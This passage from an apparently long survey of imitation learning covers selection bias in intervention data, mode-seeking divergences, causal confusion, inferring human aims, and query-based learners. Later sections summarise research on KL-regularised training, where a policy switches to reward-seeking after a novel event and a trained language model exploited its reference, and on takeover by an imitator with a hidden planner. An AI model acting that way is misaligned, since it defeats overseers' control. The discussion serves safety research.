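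The correction reduces precision because each left turn now stands for five. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 500 recordings are worth about 320 equally weighted ones. More recordings can restore the lost precision but cannot correct a wrong weight. If the engineer mistakenly believes that the teacher takes over 40% of the time when intending to go left, each left turn gets a weight of 2.5, and the estimate settles at two-thirds right turns however many recordings the engineer collects.

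An engineer can find the correct weights from the robot's log if the teacher's decision to take over depends only on the state. Cortes and colleagues estimate the chance of selection from the share of all visits to a state that produced a label, and a robot records every state it visits. This selection changes the mix of states but not the mix of actions within each state. If the decision also depends on what the teacher intended to do, the engineer needs a separate probability for each intended action. The engineer cannot estimate these probabilities from the log, because nobody records the intention of a teacher who does not take over. The same requirement applies to patient data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) states that weighting by the probability of participation is unbiased if the analyst has observed every variable that affects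 selection, and if the sample and the target population cover the same cases.

In the original example, where the robot always drifts left, the chance of recording a left turn is zero, so there are no left turns to reweight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study this problem in systems that learn from logs of their own past choices, such as film recommenders. If the old system never tried some actions, a learner that relies on reweighting can choose a much worse policy even with unlimited data. In one example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on untried actions, the learner may prefer it, because the weighted average leaves those actions out, which is equivalent to giving them a reward of 0, the highest possible.

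They compare three ways around the problem. A learner can avoid untried actions altogether, guess their rewards from similar cases, or consider only policies that rarely use them. They find the last particularly effective. Avoiding the left side may be acceptable for a robot that only has to get past the obstacle, but it preserves the bias if the robot has to reproduce how often people pass on each side.

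Another approach is to model how the teacher decides. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that the teacher compares an intended action a with what he or she expects the robot to do:

Pr(takeover | a, s) = Φ( Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − c ).

Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward expected after it. Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the teacher expects from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If c is 1, the teacher takes over 98% of the time when Q(s, a) exceeds Q̄(s) by 3, and 16% of the time when the two are equal. An approach without a takeover is therefore evidence that the robot was doing nearly as well as the teacher would have. The learner trains its policy and its model of the teacher's expectations together, from both kinds of evidence.

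This should help when people take over because the robot is doing badly. It does not help at the obstacle, where both sides are equally good and the formula gives the same chance of a takeover whichever way the teacher intends to go. If the interventions all steer right, a learner that used the formula to explain them would tend to rate the right side as better.

Other models have the same or related limitations. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) defines the chance of a takeover as a function of the state and the robot's action, which leaves out the teacher's intention. *RLIF* (2023) assumes a fixed probability of a takeover once the robot's action is worse than the teacher's by a set margin, and notes that real people may behave differently. Korkmaz and Bıyık use only the current state and assume that the teacher predicts the robot accurately. However, *Enhancing Goal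 Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) finds that people's decisions also depend on what the robot did beforehand, and *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that people tend to step in when progress stalls.

Late takeovers also leave a gap in the data. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the teacher steps in when the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. If a steady drift has to reach a metre before the teacher steps in, the data contain no human response to a drift of half a metre. A driving policy would then be trained on recoveries from the edge of the lane, without examples of the small corrections that keep a car near the middle.

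The most dependable remedy is to fix in advance the probability that each intention enters the data. If the teacher is asked on a random 5% of approaches which way they would go, every intention has the same known chance of being recorded. STAGGER has this property because it picks the states to label at random. The remedy works only if the teacher answers as they would have acted.

### A single-peaked policy lands between the modes

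Even with perfectly representative recordings, a learner can fail because its policy cannot represent the distribution of human actions. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left round an obstacle and sometimes right. The learner's policy is a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so behaviour cloning places that peak between the two routes and the car drives into the obstacle.

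Squared error caused the same problem in the earlier example, so a different loss might seem to be the cure. Whether it is depends on the policy class. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss looks for the policy q that is closest to the teacher's distribution p by a measure called the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Reversing the roles of p and q gives the reverse KL divergence:

forward KL = Σ p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) ),

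reverse KL = Σ q(a) ln( q(a)/p(a) ).

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The forward version averages over the teacher's actions, so it becomes very large if the learner gives almost no probability to something the teacher does. It has no separate penalty for actions the teacher never takes. The reverse version averages over the learner's actions, so it heavily penalises anything the teacher would almost never do, but only lightly penalises the learner for leaving out some of the teacher's actions.

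The two drivers from earlier steer at −10 and +10 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. In this example, the learner can choose any normal distribution. The table compares a broad one that covers both routes with a narrow one that covers only the right-hand route.

| Learner's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10.2 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Mean +10, standard deviation 2 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

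Forward KL is lower for the broad policy, and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. If any angle within 5 degrees of straight ahead hits the obstacle, the broad policy hits it on about 38% of approaches, while the human drivers hit it on about 0.6%. More recordings only make the estimate of the mean, 0, more precise. If the policy class included distributions with two peaks, both measures would be zero at the true distribution, so minimising either would give the same policy. This is why some learners use models that can represent several modes.

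Ke and colleagues checked this reasoning on problems small enough to examine every policy. In one, the teacher picks actions a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or follow a mixed policy that picks each of them with a small probability and c the rest of the time. The mixed policy has the lowest forward KL. Even if it picks c 80% of the time, its divergence is ln 5, about 1.6, whereas always picking a or always picking b gives an infinite divergence. Minimising reverse KL selects one of the two single-action policies, unless the mixed policy picks c only rarely. On a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, the policy chosen by forward KL went through the centre, while the one chosen by reverse KL went round it.

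Reverse KL is harder to estimate from human data than forward KL. Forward KL requires only the learner's probability for each action the teacher took, which the learner can calculate. Reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for each action the learner might take, including actions missing from the recordings. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this may take exponentially many samples, and that no finite sample can show which actions a teacher would never take. They suggest querying the teacher in states the learner visits, which makes the estimate easier. Their larger tests, on simulated walking robots, used teachers with a single mode. Training in those tests became reliable only after they mixed in some of the task's true reward. The small problems show clearly what kind of policy minimises reverse KL, but there is much less evidence that a learner can minimise it with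 human demonstrations.

Dropping a mode also causes problems. A traffic simulator trained this way would show every car passing on the right, with a steering variance of 4 instead of 104. If each mode belongs to a different group of drivers, the simulation would leave out one group entirely. A robot that only needs to get past may be unaffected until something blocks the right-hand side.

The learner may also settle on the wrong mode. When modes are well separated and equally wide, the reverse KL of matching only one of them is ln(1/w), where w is that mode's share of the teacher's behaviour. This is 0.05 for a mode with a 95% share and 3.0 for one with a 5% share, so a learner that compared the two would choose the common one. But training makes small adjustments, and a learner that starts near the rare mode may stay there. Ke and colleagues originally argued that copying one mode well is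 preferable in "many" imitation tasks. A revised version of their paper makes the more defensible claim that this is true only for "some" tasks in which the dominant mode is desirable.

### Information that the learner lacks, or misuses

A van hides part of the pavement from a car's camera, but the driver can see past it. On one approach in ten, a pedestrian is standing in the hidden part, and the driver brakes on exactly those approaches. In the recordings, the driver therefore brakes 10% of the time for the same camera image. A learner that estimates this probability perfectly will brake at random on 10% of its approaches, so it will brake for only one pedestrian in ten. It will act differently from the driver on 18% of approaches, even though it brakes equally often.

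This driver is perfectly consistent. The braking looks like within-teacher variation only because the learner's state leaves out the pedestrian. DAgger would not help, since the driver would also label a tenth of these images "brake". A car that cannot see behind the van should slow down every time, a policy the driver never demonstrates. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the harm that can come from copying a better-informed teacher. Its remedy, ADVISOR, varies the weight given to imitation so that the learner can rely on rewards where the teacher's example does not help. That requires a reward signal, which many imitation projects lack.

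A learner may be able to recover some of the missing information from earlier observations. If the camera recorded the pedestrian walking behind the van three seconds earlier, a policy that receives the last few seconds of video can brake for the same reason as the driver. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) recommends policies that use history this way when the teacher saw things that the recordings leave out.

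Some influences are hidden from the teacher as well as the learner. Shao gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner without access to the date may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. An analyst can correct this with an instrumental variable, which affects the action and affects the outcome only through that action. A rise in fuel prices makes tickets more expensive without making people want to fly more, so the change in sales that follows shows the effect of price alone. Shao adapts related methods to imitation and proves limits on how much worse the learner can do than the teacher. These limits depend on assumptions about how the hidden influences work, and recordings alone may not be enough to check those assumptions.

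Extra information can also do harm. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) shows that a learner may rely on a by-product of the teacher's action instead of its cause. The standard example is a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers brake for many frames in a row, so when the light is on in one frame, the driver is very likely to be braking in the next.

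In a recording of 1,000 frames with five 20-frame stretches of braking, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after the stretch ends. That is ten errors, or 99% accuracy, and the rule will do equally well on new recordings of the driver. When the learner drives by itself, the light stays off until the learner brakes, so the learner never brakes. A learner that could not see the dashboard would have had to watch the road. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a case where more data can make performance worse, but the harm comes from an additional input, not from additional recordings.

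De Haan and colleagues propose training policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the learner act or by asking the teacher. They tested the idea only in simplified settings. DAgger also addresses the problem. When the learner fails to brake for a hazard, the teacher labels that state "brake" although the light is off, which breaks the correlation between the light and braking. Samples of a different kind can therefore remove causal confusion, unlike the error in the example of the pedestrian behind the van.

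*Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on fast drone flight, summarises several other forms of this problem that later researchers found. Policies that receive their own recent actions tend to repeat them, which Wen and colleagues named the copycat problem. Driving policies that receive the car's speed have an inertia problem. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary for the next frame, so the learner may never start moving. One remedy is to give more weight to the moments when the teacher's action changes, since copying the last action fails there. Another is to hide the misleading input during some or all of training. But *Aero-VPA* found that when the learner no longer received its last velocity command, it relied on the measured velocity instead, which is nearly the same signal.

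Other methods try to identify the inputs that matter. OREO randomly hides whole objects in the image so that the policy cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns a graph of which observations directly influence the action. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they demonstrate and encourages the learner to attend to the same places. Combining it with OREO improves on OREO alone. Gaze is a different kind of human data, and it can separate two explanations that recorded actions cannot.

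*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects the dashboard light to the problem of missing information by treating the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the camera shows the hazard clearly, the learner could have learned the correct rule and needs only a reason to prefer it to relying on the light. If the hazard is out of view, the light may be the only clue to it in the recordings, and hiding the light would leave the learner guessing.

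### Telling aims from mistakes

Suppose now that the learner sees everything the teacher sees, records every action and can represent any policy. With enough data, it can copy the teacher exactly. An engineer who wants competent driving may still prefer to keep the teacher's aims and discard the mistakes, but the recordings may not be enough to do this.

A driver who brakes late before bends may enjoy speed and brake exactly when intended, or may want a gentle ride and misjudge the distance. If both explanations predict the same braking in every state, any set of recordings is equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other, so recording more bends does not change the odds between these two.

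Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, make this argument general. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns wants into actions and includes any systematic mistakes. For any human policy, at least three very different pairs fit perfectly:

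- The planner never makes a mistake, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner always picks the worst action, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner follows the person's policy whatever the reward, and the reward is 0 everywhere.

None of these is a believable account of a driver, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations does not rule them out if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Each of the three needs little more than a description of the person's policy, and its length is within a small constant of the shortest possible. The account that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe both human aims and the many ways in which people fall short of them.

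A traffic simulator doesn't need to know which explanation is correct, because they all lead to the same behaviour. The learner does need to know when it has to do better than the teacher, or act in circumstances that change the teacher's mistakes. With better brakes, for example, the driver who likes speed would want to brake even later, while the one who misjudges distance would still want a gentle ride.

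A smaller version of the ambiguity appears in common models of noisy teachers. Many researchers assume that a person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β measures how carefully they choose. A teacher who picks the better of two actions 73% of the time has βΔQ = 1, where ΔQ is the difference in value. The difference may be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with a less careful teacher whose β is 0.1, and observing more choices in that state only makes the estimate of the product more exact. Assuming that β is the same in every state helps. If the teacher then picks the better action 88% of the time in another state, the difference in value there is twice as large. Korkmaz and Bıyık go further and in effect set β to 1.

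Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) test how well such assumptions work in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. One version of their method learns the teacher's planner from tasks where the reward is known, then uses it to infer the reward on new tasks. For example, if a driver told to stop exactly at a line overshoots by two metres on average, the engineer can allow for two metres when inferring where the driver meant to stop elsewhere. The other version assumes that the teacher is close to rational and begins its search from a planner that makes no mistakes.

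They tested both on programs with built-in biases. Learning the planner could produce better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They conclude that engineers will need some knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. The method also assumes that a person's bias is the same in different situations, but a driver who overshoots a line on a test track may judge distances differently in traffic.

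Other kinds of feedback can distinguish explanations that fit a person's actions equally well. After watching two recordings of the same bend, the driver who misjudges distance would prefer the one with earlier braking, and the driver who enjoys speed would not. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides a way to combine such evidence by treating demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as choices from different sets of options, all made by a person who is approximately rational about the same reward.

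Learning from comparisons still assumes that people are approximately rational, but people can also make systematic mistakes when they compare. Comparisons can also mislead the learner in the same way as the dashboard light. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners inferred the wrong reward from people's preferences between attempts, even with a large number of comparisons.

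## Theory: asking the human when unsure, and matching results instead of behaviour

When the recordings fit several policies, behaviour cloning picks one and acts on it. A more cautious learner could keep track of all of them and leave the choice to the teacher when the policies would act differently. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give an algorithm that does this and prove limits on how far its behaviour can differ from the teacher's.

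Most proofs about imitation assume that the task restarts, so a learner that crashes a car gets a new one for its next attempt. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and have their learner act in one continuous stream of events, like a sales representative who cannot restart a client relationship after a bad email. They also let a policy depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can represent a driver who passes the second obstacle on the left because they passed the first one that way.

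### Acting only where the candidates agree

The learner starts with a list of candidate policies and a prior weight for each, which is the probability that this candidate is the teacher's policy. At every step it does the following:

1. Multiply each candidate's prior weight by the probability that the candidate gave to every action the teacher has chosen so far, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The learner's own actions do not count as evidence.
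2. Rank the candidates by weight. Shortlist each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The engineer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the teacher to choose the action.

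Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second stays on the shortlist because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, but the third drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. If the first candidate goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the second chooses each with probability 0.5, the minimums are 0.5 for left and 0.1 for right. The learner therefore goes left 50% of the time, goes right 10% of the time, and asks the human the remaining 40% of the time.

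A smaller α makes the learner more cautious. With α at 0.05, the third candidate would join the shortlist. If that candidate goes left with probability 0.2, the minimum for left falls to 0.2 and the learner asks the human 70% of the time.

If every shortlisted candidate gave each side a probability of 0.5, the minimums would sum to 1 and the learner would never ask. The learner asks because it is uncertain about the teacher's probabilities, so a teacher who varies in a known way causes no queries. Methods that eliminate a candidate after one disagreement cannot distinguish this uncertainty from known variation. The decision to ask also does not depend on what the teacher was about to do, so the answers avoid the selection bias that distorts interventions.

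Taking minimums ensures that the learner's own probability for an action never exceeds the teacher's, as long as the teacher's true policy is on the shortlist. Queries add the teacher's probability multiplied by the chance of a query, θ, so the total is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the teacher acted alone. An action the teacher would never take therefore has probability zero.

The combined behaviour can still differ from the teacher's while the learner is uncertain. If the even-handed candidate in the example is the true one, the teacher goes left half the time, but the system does so with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. These excesses can multiply from step to step, so the guarantees depend on θ shrinking.

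### What the proofs promise

Write w for the prior weight of the teacher's true policy and A for the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

Pr(true policy always on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − α/w,

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The second sum is finite even though it covers an unlimited future, so queries must become rare, but they need not stop. The learner's policy converges to the teacher's in the same sense, provided the true policy stays on the shortlist.

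The constants in the bound are very large. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true policy stays on the shortlist with a probability of at least 99%, but with two actions the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The learner could ask at every step for longer than any project lasts without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

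The learner needed far fewer queries in the paper's toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits if the recommendations are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner queried the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the agent handled only about 4% of the requests.

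Another theorem bounds the probability of any event that would be unlikely if the teacher acted alone. Unlike guarantees based on average loss, it needs no limit on how bad the event is. If the teacher would never cause the event, the bound is zero while the true policy stays on the shortlist. For other events, the bound is very weak. Over 1,000 steps, with w and α as above, it guarantees a probability below 1% only for events that the teacher would cause with probability less than about e^(−78,000,000).

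All of this requires the true policy to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Suppose a driver goes left 70% of the time and the only candidates are the two from the example, which go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The driver's answers tend to favour the second, which is slightly closer to the truth, until the first drops off the shortlist. From then on the learner goes left half the time and never asks again, because the shortlist no longer contains candidates that differ. The learner is left with a bias that further answers might have exposed.

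The engineer could include every policy that a computer program can calculate in a reasonable time, giving longer programs smaller prior weights. The list is then much more likely to contain a good description of the teacher, but w becomes tiny, and α should be smaller still. It can help to let the teacher choose every action at first, since the weight on the true policy nearly doubles whenever half the candidates confidently predict the wrong action. Searching through so many programs is still far beyond any real computer, so practical systems use rough substitutes, such as disagreement among a few neural networks, for which these proofs do not hold.

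### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

Some systems train a policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a model that imitates people. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, with the imitative model in the teacher's place. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this approach as standard for the leading language models of the time.

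Suppose a driver would never run a red light, but the imitation gives this a probability of 0.001 because the recordings can't rule it out. Training minimises the forward KL divergence from driver to imitation, which is only about 0.001 here. A policy that always runs the light would incur an infinite penalty if the system compared it with the driver. If the system compares it with the imitation, the penalty is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

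Their main theorem extends the problem to every unfamiliar situation. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers all computable policies and halves a policy's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Any candidate program has a variant that behaves identically until some event first occurs, then pursues the highest reward. If the variant were only 20 bits longer, it would have about a millionth of the original's weight. Recordings made before the event couldn't reduce that share, because both programs predict the same actions until then. The total penalty for following the variant for the rest of the system's life would be at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9.

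More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The theorem's companion result shows that this happens slowly, because the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

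They also trained a language model with rewards, using the predictive model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The reference tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic, and consider current systems too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it. The experiment also did not test their claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple.

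The proposed remedy is to replace ordinary imitation with the learner that asks for help. If any shortlisted candidate gives the driver zero probability of running a red light, that learner does too, and the penalty for taking the action is infinite. While the true policy is on the shortlist, the learner's probabilities never exceed the teacher's, so a policy that is close to the learner in reverse KL is at least as close to the teacher. Nobody can test this yet, because the learner requires too much computation.

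### Matching the teacher's results

If only results matter, the learner can model how good each action is instead of how often the teacher takes it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* introduces OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), a method based on this idea.

Let Q_E(s, a) be the total reward expected if the learner takes action a in state s and the teacher does everything after that. A standard identity gives the learner's regret:

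regret = sum over steps of the average of Σ (π_E(a | s) − π(a | s)) × Q_E(s, a).

The inner sum is over actions, and the average is over the states the learner visits. Suppose passing on either side is worth 1 and hitting the obstacle is worth 0. Moving probability from left to right doesn't change the expected value, but each percentage point moved to hitting the obstacle lowers it by 0.01.

The learner never sees any rewards, so it does not know Q_E. It has a list of candidate value functions and assumes that Q_E is one of them. OVI then learns what to do at each step of the task in turn:

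1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the teacher what to do in the states they lead to.
2. Start with a policy that picks actions at random.
3. Find the candidate value function that rates the teacher's answers furthest above the current policy.
4. Raise the probability of the actions that this function rates highly. Repeat from step 3 many times, then average the resulting policies.

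This produces a policy that doesn't score much lower than the teacher under any candidate function. Since Q_E is one of the candidates, the learner's reward must be close to the teacher's.

The list of candidate functions determines which human choices the learner can ignore. Suppose the teacher always passes on the left, and the list includes a function that gives the right side a value of 0, as if something blocked it. Under that function, a learner that goes right scores lower than the teacher, so OVI has to go left too. The learner can ignore the teacher's preference only if the choice of side makes no difference under any function on the list.

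### Why OVI has to query the teacher

The value of passing on the right is calculated as if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher always passed on the left, the demonstrations don't cover the road beyond the right-hand side, so the learner may not know what to do there. OVI can go there and query the teacher.

To prove that queries are necessary, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* constructs two tasks, each with three states and two steps, and a list of two candidate value functions. Any learner that builds its policy from those functions using only demonstrations has an average regret of at least 0.25 in one of the tasks, even with unlimited data. Such a learner has to treat equally valued actions alike, so it sometimes takes an action that the teacher never takes and ends up in a state for which it has no data. A separate theorem shows that, for any method that uses only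 demonstrations, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows with the number of states, even though the list still contains only two functions.

To bring regret below ε, OVI needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε⁴ in the worst case, so halving the permitted regret multiplies the queries by 16. The bound also grows with the fifth power of the horizon, much faster than the bound for behaviour cloning. A variant called OVI+ reduces the queries to the order of 1/ε² by reusing the teacher's answers and running the learner again to collect fresh attempts. The learner still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ attempts, which is a good trade when simulator time is easier to get than human time. These bounds depend on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the teacher's policy.

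The experiments tested whether OVI helps a learner too small to represent the teacher's policy. In four simulated control tasks, the teachers were neural networks with two layers of 64 units, trained by trial and error. The learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer, and each method received ten demonstrations or ten rounds of labelled attempts. At 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well. As the learners shrank, both deteriorated, while OVI did better than either at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, a value-based method without queries, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. The tested version of OVI simplified the algorithm in the proof by using one policy for all steps.

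In a separate artificial task, OVI's reward approached the teacher's much faster than DAgger's did, but OVI's behaviour did not become more like the teacher's as it learned.

### When the teacher's own results are poor

OVI's guarantee is relative to the teacher, so it permits results as poor as the teacher's. Whether OVI can do better depends, again, on the candidate value functions. Suppose one of two actions is right and the other wrong, and the teacher picks the right one 70% of the time. If the only candidate gives the right action a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, OVI keeps raising the probability of the right action and overtakes the teacher. If there is also a second candidate with these values reversed, a learner that picks the right action with probability p has an expected value 0.7 − p below the teacher's under the first function and p − 0.7 below it under the second. The larger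 of these shortfalls is smallest at p = 0.7, so the learner copies the teacher's 30% error rate.

The engineer can therefore remove human mistakes only by ruling out, in advance, the value functions that would make those mistakes sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity between aims and mistakes. Queries do not resolve it, because the teacher makes the same mistakes when answering. The control experiments did not examine this problem, since their teachers were programs trained to do the tasks well.

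### Asking the human to adapt

Sometimes the learner cannot reproduce what the human does but could do the task another way. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes that the human then change how they do it. It describes a game with a human, a learner and a classifier, a second AI system that predicts whether the human or the learner produced a given attempt. Training rewards the learner when the classifier attributes its attempt to the human. The human must always complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that the classifier attributes to the learner.

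This extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The real examples are fixed in that technique, but here the person supplying them cooperates.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. A classifier trained to tell the two apart may adopt the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". If the human gets a star in 30% of games, this rule identifies the player correctly 65% of the time when each plays half the games. A learner trained to look human will then chase stars and may score very little, even if it could have matched the human's score without them. Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier, notice the rule and stop collecting stars. The classifier then has to find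 another difference, and the process repeats.

He compares this with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, which also alternates between finding a measure that separates human from machine and training the machine to do well on it. Their method assumes that the machine can do as well as the human on any such measure, which is false for the star. Their method also reproduces every human quirk that its measures can detect.

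The proposal works only if the human and the learner share some way of doing the task, which they don't if one can only walk and the other can only crawl. The human also has to understand what the classifier responds to, which may be hard when the difference is a subtle pattern of movement instead of a star. Christiano suggests software assistance, such as letting the human direct a character by giving instructions like "move to point X", so that the path looks less distinctively human.

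Once the system is in use, the human would take part only occasionally, on decisions picked at random or flagged as possible errors. The human would choose an action without seeing the learner's, and the classifier would predict which of the two was the human's. Picking decisions at random avoids the selection problem of interventions, but the human changes their answers to suit the learner, so the answers are no longer samples of ordinary human behaviour.

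### Whether more data would make this unnecessary

In the online post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen, the first author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposes recording groups of people as they work at a computer and learning their joint policy from the keystrokes. He hoped that many fast copies of such an imitation could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. In the comments, he argues that Christiano's compromise does no better than plain imitation and may combine the disadvantages of imitation and training for approval.

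Cohen accepts that an imitator can fail if it has too few samples or approximates ideal prediction badly. Otherwise, he argues, it will learn everything people do that it is able to learn. This is a good reply if the learner misses the star because it has seen too few people collect one. If its network is too small or its controls are too slow, more recordings will not help, and fitting them may produce behaviour that falls between two human strategies, as it does with a single-peaked policy. Christiano's proposal is for a learner with limited abilities, so Cohen's argument doesn't make it unnecessary.

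Commenters also disputed how much data accurate imitation would take. One argued that an imitator would need far more data and computing power than a capable system trained on rewards, because it must reproduce human quirks that are irrelevant to the task. Cohen replied that a system acting in the world also has to predict people, and that an imitator needs to model them only in situations they will face. He conceded that learning from rewards takes much less data for chess, and somewhat less for driving. Neither side estimated how many recordings either kind of system would need.

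David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a different worry. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible learner that imitates them will probably learn to plan, but it may not plan exactly as humans do. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Krueger added that highly effective planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner might find it first. Cohen answered that a Bayesian learner would quickly reject that explanation, since the people in the recordings do not try to take over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument but thought that a neural network might pass through a dangerous stage after learning to plan and before learning human limits.

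Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, develop Cohen's side of the argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, but Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitation learner to imitate people well. They answer six counterarguments, including Krueger's. They say a model that acts like a human in most situations but plans perfectly in a few special ones would be a strangely cumbersome explanation of the recordings.

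The argument depends mostly on the inference that an advanced system will imitate people well, and Cohen and Hutter do not say how much human data that would take. Their case is weakest for a system that is capable enough to do harm but still imitates people poorly. They also admit that one of their replies is not decisive, because whether training would remove a hidden planner inside a neural network depends on the network's design.

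This is compatible with the theorem about unfamiliar events, which Cohen and Hutter proved with Bengio and Russell, if the imitator only samples from its predictions. Even though the theorem implies that an imitator cannot rule out a switch to reward-seeking after something new happens, in the example with 20 extra bits it leaves the dangerous variant a weight of about one in a million. An imitator that gave such behaviour no more weight than that would seldom act on it. Training the same system to maximise a reward could make the behaviour routine, so the safety argument does not extend to a system that uses an imitation of people only as its starting point.

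## Experiments with simulated teachers

An experimenter who writes a program to play the teacher knows the teacher's distribution. If the program passes an obstacle on the left 70% of the time and the trained learner does so 60% of the time, the learner is off by ten percentage points. The experimenter couldn't calculate this error as directly for a human teacher, whose true probability is unknown. The experimenter can also make the program more variable while keeping everything else the same, and can query it thousands of times, which would tire a human teacher.

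The programs in Li and Zhang's tests always gave the same answer in a given state. Other researchers have written programs whose answers vary, contradict one another or contain mistakes, to test whether a learner can still learn from them.

### Two good teachers who disagree

Many interactive learners ask for help when they are uncertain. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* explains why this fails when teachers differ. Suppose teacher A always passes an obstacle on the left, teacher B always passes on the right, both routes are equally good, and each teacher answers half of the queries. A learner that models the teachers perfectly gives each side a probability of 0.5. The entropy of its prediction, −Σ p ln p, is then 0.69, the highest value possible for two actions. If the learner asks whenever entropy exceeds 0.5, it will never stop asking at this obstacle,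 because further answers cannot lower the entropy.

A half-trained learner that gives left a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of only 0.33. As it learns more about these teachers, its entropy rises towards 0.69, so it asks more often. Raising the threshold above 0.69 would stop the useless queries, but the learner would then never ask about any choice between two actions, even if it knew nothing. Predicting its own errors does not help either, because however well it has learned, it gives the teacher's action a probability of only 0.5.

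In principle, the learner can separate its own uncertainty from the teachers' variation by comparing several models that fit the data, as Cohen and colleagues' learner does with its shortlist. It can, for example, take the entropy of the models' averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every model predicts an even split between left and right, both entropies are 0.69 and the difference is zero, so the learner has no reason to ask. If half the models predict "always left" and the other half "always right", the individual entropies are zero and the difference is 0.69, so an answer would be useful.

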